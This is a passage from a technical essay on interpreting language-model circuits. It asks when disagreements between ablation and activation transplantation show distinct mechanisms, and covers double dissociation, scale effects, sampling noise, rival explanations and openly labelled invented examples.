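The experiment is also not a double dissociation in Teuber's sense, because nobody removed a formal circuit to see whether functional abilities survived. Instead, the researchers corrupted everything outside each circuit and tested what the circuit could still do, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. Removing the circuits might well have harmed both kinds of task, since every circuit contained connections from all of the model's MLP layers. Excluding the connections common to all the circuits at least halved their size,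 but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* comes closer to the neuropsychological design, because the researchers ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks in the study, which ranged from addition to science questions. To find a task's circuit, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect on each of 1,000 examples, then kept the units selected for at least half of the examples. They set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

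Their *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy on a task after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop after ablating each of the other circuits. This compares different lesions on the same task, as Shallice recommended. If the gap were positive for every pair of tasks, the circuits would show the crossed pattern that a single shared resource can't explain. The researchers also measured *reuse*, the share of each example's selected units that belonged to the task's circuit. They estimated the effects with EAP-IG and RelP.

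| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits were built from attention heads and MLP layers, almost the same units appeared for every example of a task, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. A researcher who tested only addition would have found a stable circuit whose removal ruined addition, without learning that it also ruined the other tasks. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP layers.

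The researchers also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this damaged the other tasks at least as much as the target task. Addition was the exception: ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is a clear single dissociation, but no other task showed the reverse effect that a double dissociation requires.

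Ablating neuron circuits produced large specificity gaps, the study's best evidence for crossed deficits. The indirect object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged. The neurons in a task's circuit also made up only about 4% of those selected for a typical example. The crossed pattern shows that some neurons matter more for one task than for others, but not that the model uses the same neurons each time it performs the task. Some neurons in the circuit may also respond to the subject matter, such as digits, rather than carry out the task's computation. Testing them on a different task that uses digits would help to distinguish these possibilities.

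The search method had a surprisingly large influence on the circuits. For heads and MLP layers, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks was higher, at 0.56. Differences between circuits therefore don't necessarily reflect differences between tasks.

### Crossing tasks and crossing interventions

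These experiments all compare two or more lesions on two or more tasks, using one kind of intervention throughout. A disagreement between ablation and transplantation comes from a different design, in which the researcher applies two kinds of intervention to the same task. The equivalent in neuropsychology would be to remove a brain area in one patient, stimulate it in another and give both patients the same test. Different results would be interesting, but nobody would take them as evidence that the test involves two abilities.

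Even a perfectly crossed pattern between components and interventions doesn't require separate mechanisms for separate tasks. For example, a model could choose between "Mary" and "John" by adding three contributions into a score and answering "Mary" if the score is positive. Component A contributes +2 on both prompts. Component B contributes 0 on prompt 1 and −3 on prompt 2. Everything else contributes −1 on both. The table shows the score and answer when each prompt is the receiver and the other is the donor.

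| Intervention | Prompt 1 as receiver | Prompt 2 as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1, "Mary" | −2, "John" |
| Zero A | −1, "John" | −4, "John" |
| Transplant A | +1, "Mary" | −2, "John" |
| Zero B | +1, "Mary" | +1, "Mary" |
| Transplant B | −2, "John" | +1, "Mary" |

On prompt 1, removing A changes the answer but transplanting it does not, while the reverse holds for B. This is a clean double dissociation, yet the model performs one task by computing one sum, and nothing in it compensates for damage. The pattern arises because A is active on prompt 1 but has the same value on both prompts, whereas B is inactive on prompt 1 but active on prompt 2. If prompt 2 is the receiver instead, the dissociation disappears, since either intervention on B changes the answer and neither intervention on A does.

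The pattern appears on prompt 1 because two of the four interventions do nothing there. Transplanting A replaces +2 with +2, and zeroing B replaces 0 with 0. The crossed results show which interventions changed an activation. In a classical double dissociation, each patient has the same lesion for both tasks, so a difference between the patient's two scores can't come from a difference in the lesion. Zeroing and transplanting change a component in different ways, and the relation between the two changes varies from one component to another, so crossing them doesn't provide the control that crossing tasks does.

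A and B play different roles. One provides a constant push towards "Mary", and the other distinguishes the prompts. But two terms in a sum can differ in this way without belonging to separate mechanisms, so the crossing can't show that A and B do.

Bergeron describes an approach from Saul Sternberg that treats two processes as distinct if one manipulation changes only the first and another changes only the second. This requires a separate measure of each process, but a logit difference taken after an ablation and again after a transplant is only one measure.

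Guo and colleagues' crossover between subject and relation is closer to the classical design, because they used swaps throughout and varied what the donor shared with the receiver. The usual objections to double dissociations therefore apply, but the crossover does not confuse a difference between interventions with a difference between mechanisms. To test whether two heads serve different tasks, a researcher would need to apply the same intervention to both heads on both tasks and report all four results.

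## When a disagreement shows distinct mechanisms

Researchers who infer distinct mechanisms from a disagreement between ablation and transplantation are relying on an argument of this form:

1. Ablating a component and transplanting its activation have different effects on the model's behaviour.
2. No rival explanation accounts for the difference.
3. So the component has two roles, or it works by a different mechanism from another component that responds differently to the two tests.

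The first premise is easy to establish. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, the two interventions disagreed on every circuit tested. The argument depends mostly on the second premise and on what the conclusion means by "distinct".

### What "distinct mechanisms" could mean

Two mechanisms may carry different information. To show this, a researcher needs donors that change one piece of information at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A donor in Italian changes only the language, and "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If transplanting one component affects the output only when the landmark changes, and transplanting another affects it only when the language changes, the two components carry different information. An ablation can't show this because it removes both kinds of information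 at once.

Mechanisms may also use *different downstream routes*. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these arrangements look the same when we patch whole components. Path patching can distinguish them, because A has a direct connection to the output only in the second.

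The hardest claim to support is that two mechanisms perform *different computations*. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A model can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or count the numbers to find duplicates. They wrote four sorting solutions and two counting solutions as transformers, and made 100 variants of each. All the variants were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish the methods.

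Their test checks whether a variant's internal representations resemble those of its own model more than those of another model. If the variant's representations don't, the two models get a score close to 1. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test compares whole models, so a researcher would have to adapt it to compare two components of the same model.

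Circuits with different structures may perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits for copying sequences of rare or common tokens. Some connections were specific to one group of tokens, but adding them to the connections common to all the circuits improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97% as much as on that group.

The paper sets three conditions for real specialization. The circuits must transfer poorly to each other's inputs, removing the specialized part must harm performance on its own inputs in particular, and the internal representations must differ along separate causal pathways. A disagreement between ablation and transplantation does not establish any of these by itself.

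### Metric and scale

Two effects can be equal on one scale and unequal on another. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. Over 100 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The effect of speeding up by 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed if we measure time, but not if we measure speed.

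The same thing happens with logits and probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and the score $s$ is the logit difference. The probability of the right name is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

In this invented example, the score is always 2 higher with a head's clean activation than with its corrupted one. Only the starting score differs between hard and easy prompts.

| Run | Score, hard prompts | Probability, hard prompts | Score, easy prompts | Probability, easy prompts |
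|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −5 | 0.7% | −1 | 26.9% |
| Denoised | −3 | 4.7% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Noised | −1 | 26.9% | +3 | 95.3% |
| Clean | +1 | 73.1% | +5 | 99.3% |

On the hard prompts, denoising raises the probability by 4 percentage points and noising lowers it by 46. In logits, both effects are exactly 2 and the interaction is zero, although it appears strong in probabilities. On the easy prompts, denoising raises the probability by 46 points and noising lowers it by 4.

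The illusion is worse when the metric is accuracy. On the hard prompts, noising makes a right answer wrong but denoising leaves a wrong answer wrong, so the head seems necessary but not sufficient, like an input to an AND gate. On the easy prompts the results reverse, and the head seems sufficient but not necessary, like an input to an OR gate. If a researcher tested one head on the hard prompts and an identical head on the easy ones, the results would form a perfect double dissociation, caused entirely by a floor effect in one set of prompts and a ceiling effect in the other.

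Two interventions can also have equal effects on probability but unequal effects on logits. Raising a probability from 50% to 70% takes about 0.85 logits, while raising it from 75% to 95% takes about 1.85.

The psychology paper *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains which interactions depend on the scale. An interaction is *removable* if some order-preserving rescaling of the scores makes it disappear. Crossover interactions are not removable. If a component raises the score in one context and lowers it in another, no order-preserving rescaling can make the two effects equal.

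Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for two heads illustrate the difference. The clean output of L11H2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers are intact, but raises it by 0.24 when they are ablated. The clean output of L9H9 raises the logit difference by 2.575 when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt, and by 0.294 when the rest runs on the clean prompt. Both of L9H9's effects are positive, so a different scale might make them equal. These figures are averages, and rescaling individual scores can change an average's sign, so a researcher should also check whether L11H2's reversal occurs on single prompt pairs.

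Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 to show why the logit difference is a sensible default. The component always changes the logit difference by 1, but its effect on the probability depends on everything else in the model. The logit difference isn't perfectly additive, though. Final normalization rescales contributions, and two heads that only add their outputs to a neuron's input can still interact in their effect on the logits if that neuron saturates.

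The logit difference can also give false positives. Suppose it is +5 on the clean prompt and −5 on the corrupted one, and a transplant damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name. The corrupted run's logit difference rises to 0, which counts as 50% recovery even though the transplant supplied no information about the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. If the transplant had restored the answer, the log probability of the right name should have risen too.

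To rule out an effect of scale, a researcher should check that the disagreement persists in logit differences and on prompts with different starting scores. A sign reversal on individual prompts is stronger evidence, because no choice of scale can remove it.

### Sampling noise

A component's measured effect also varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used a fast gradient-based estimate instead. A disagreement between an exact ablation and an estimated transplant could therefore come from the approximation.

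Even when an effect varies widely across prompts, its average becomes more certain as the number of prompts grows. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 25 prompts and 1.6% with 1,000. Sampling noise can therefore explain a modest disagreement on a few dozen prompts, but it can't plausibly explain a large one on thousands.

The right comparison is the difference between the two effects on each prompt. Suppose an ablation and a transplant are tested on 25 prompts each, and the ablation has an average effect of 1.0 (standard deviation 0.5) while the transplant has an average effect of 1.4 (standard deviation 0.7). The difference of 0.4 is 2.3 standard errors from zero if the two interventions used different prompts, but 4.7 if they used the same prompts and their effects had a correlation of 0.8.

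Méloux and colleagues also measured how much this variation changes the circuits researchers find. They made 100 datasets by *bootstrapping* (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed) and searched for a circuit with each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets, presumably because a bootstrapped dataset omits more than a third of the original prompts.

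The choice of method mattered even more for two circuits found with the same search algorithm in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a date range with a later year. One search used mean replacements and summed the scores over prompts, while the other used activations from corrupted prompts and took the median score. The circuits had an overlap of only 0.086. This is partly because one had 28 connections and the other 10, so the overlap would be only 0.36 even if the larger contained the smaller. But an overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections.

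Changing only the replacement value left an overlap of 0.571, so most of the change came from switching to the median. The two nearly separate circuits had almost the same error rate, 0.19 and 0.20. Finding a component in one circuit but not in another is therefore weak evidence that the two interventions found different mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. For a disagreement about a single component, a confidence interval for the difference between its ablation and transplantation effects is more useful. If the researcher picked the component because its results disagreed, that interval should be computed on new prompts.

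### The remaining rivals

The other rival explanations also make predictions that a researcher can test:

| Rival explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | One fixed weight predicts the effect of every inserted value | No single weight fits zero, the mean and several donors |
| Redundancy | Spare components keep their normal outputs, and ablating them together causes a disproportionate loss | Ablating the suspected spares together causes no extra loss |
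| Self-repair | Later components change their outputs to reduce the loss | Freezing them does not increase the loss |
| Unnatural activations | The effect depends on activity that natural runs don't produce | The effect survives when later activity stays natural |
| Donor choice | The disagreement depends on what differs between donor and receiver | It persists with donors that vary the same feature in different ways |
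| Insensitive test | The intervention would miss a real effect of the relevant size | It detects a known effect of that size in a comparable case |

None of these tests is conclusive. For example, Liu and Chen found that checking that each neuron stays within its natural range often misses unnatural combinations of activations.

The choice of donor or corruption can determine where an effect appears. Earlier work on factual recall added random noise to the prompt's token embeddings and found that restoring MLP layers had its largest effect around layer 16. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, this peak was clear with random noise but no longer stood out when the corrupted prompt contained a different word instead. When Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the noise, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small also changed. An ablation and a transplant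 that use different corruptions may therefore show effects in different places, even if the model has only one mechanism.

An insensitive test can make a component seem unimportant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* addresses this problem with a positive control. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing of tokens. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit analysis detected the difference.

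They also calculated how small an effect their main experiment could detect. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own inputs only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. A researcher who reports that a transplant had no effect should give a similar figure. Without it, readers can't tell whether the transplant disagrees with the ablation only because the transplant experiment wasn't sensitive enough to detect an effect.

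### Diagnosing four invented components

The following data are invented. A model has a logit difference of +4 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones. A researcher intervenes on four components, A to D, over enough prompt pairs to make sampling noise negligible. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts. In the frozen runs, all components after the one being changed, and the final normalization factor, keep their values from the clean run.

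Each entry shows how much the score falls in the clean run or, for denoising, how much it rises in the corrupted run.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Noising | Denoising | Zero, frozen | Noising, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Component A adds the same amount to the score on both kinds of prompt. Zeroing removes this contribution, while the other interventions replace it with the same value. The replacement value explains the whole disagreement, so there is no reason to infer a second mechanism. Component A's contribution might still differ between other prompts, which the researcher could test with donor prompts that vary a different feature.

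**Component B** looks unimportant under ablation and important under denoising. Freezing the rest of the model raises the loss after zeroing B from 0.4 to 2.0, so the rest of the model normally compensates for 1.6 of the loss. The disagreement comes from this compensation, not from a second role for B. The table doesn't show which parts of the model compensate. One backup head could supply all 1.6, eight heads could supply 0.2 each, or part of it could come from normalization. Freezing each head and the normalization separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

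**Component C** seems necessary but not sufficient. Freezing the later components removes its whole effect, so it has no direct effect on the output. Those components need both C's clean activation and something else missing from the corrupted run, as in an AND gate. The missing part might be another component's output, or the right name if the corrupted prompt doesn't contain it. The researcher could transplant C together with likely partners, or use a corrupted prompt that keeps the names. If C and a partner both supply inputs to the same later step, they are parts of one mechanism.

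Only component D's results support two roles, but the first four columns don't show this because they also fit an additive component that contributes 4 on clean prompts and 2 on corrupted ones. Zeroing such a component would lower the score by 4, mean ablation would lower it by 1, and a transplant in either direction would change it by 2.

The frozen runs contradict this account. Freezing cuts the effect of zeroing from 4.0 to 1.0, so three quarters of that effect passes through later components. If D sent a single signal through fixed linear routes, freezing would also cut the effect of noising by three quarters, from 2.0 to 0.5. But the effect of noising stays at 2.0, so the difference between the clean and corrupted activations reaches the output directly.

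The results also don't fit a single signal with a nonlinear later route. With everything later frozen, D's direct effect is linear. Zeroing has half the direct effect of noising, so on this route zero is halfway between the clean and corrupted values. The mean is also halfway between them. If D's output were one number, zero and the mean would therefore be the same replacement, but one causes a drop of 4.0 and the other a drop of 1.0.

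D's output must therefore have at least two parts. One differs between the prompts and affects the score directly. The other is the same on both prompts and affects the score only through later components. This supports the claim that D carries different information along different routes, but it does not show that D uses a different computation to produce each part.

A serious alternative explanation is that later components fail after zeroing only because they never normally receive a zero from D. Suppose the researcher thinks the constant part of D's activation signals to later components that a name comes next. D's activation on sentences that don't call for a name should then lack this part. Transplanting that activation into the clean run should cause a loss of about 3 through later components, and freezing them should remove the loss. If both predictions held, the case for two roles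 would be much stronger, because the effect would no longer depend on an artificial value. Otherwise, the constant part might signal something else, or the loss after zeroing might be an artifact.

### Several mechanisms can fit the same results

Even if a disagreement survives all these tests, several mechanisms may fit the results of a finite set of interventions equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

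The network was small enough for an exhaustive search, which found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, meaning assignments of logical operations to neurons that fitted the neurons' activations. Two candidate algorithms were also tested by transplanting activations and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to the network's neurons.

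Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

The 85 circuits and their interpretations are weaker evidence than they seem. A circuit only had to give the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and an interpretation only had to fit the activations. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they passed tests based on transplants. These networks are far smaller than language models, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask why the problem should disappear at larger scales.

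The best reply is to claim only what the evidence can distinguish. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that fit all the available evidence an *equivalence class*. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A new intervention can likewise separate explanations that fit the results of all earlier interventions. For component B, freezing heads individually would do this.

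A researcher can also show that a component has two roles without knowing exactly what either one does, if every remaining explanation includes both. For component D, if the direct route is linear, every explanation must include a part of D's output that this route ignores. The explanations may still differ about which later component reads the constant part and what it computes. The data for B don't show two roles, because one role for B and compensation elsewhere could explain them.

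This reply only partly solves the problem. Researchers can only compare the explanations they have thought of, and an untested one might account for the results with a single role. Two explanations might also predict the same result for every possible intervention, in which case no ablation or transplant could show that only one was right. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.
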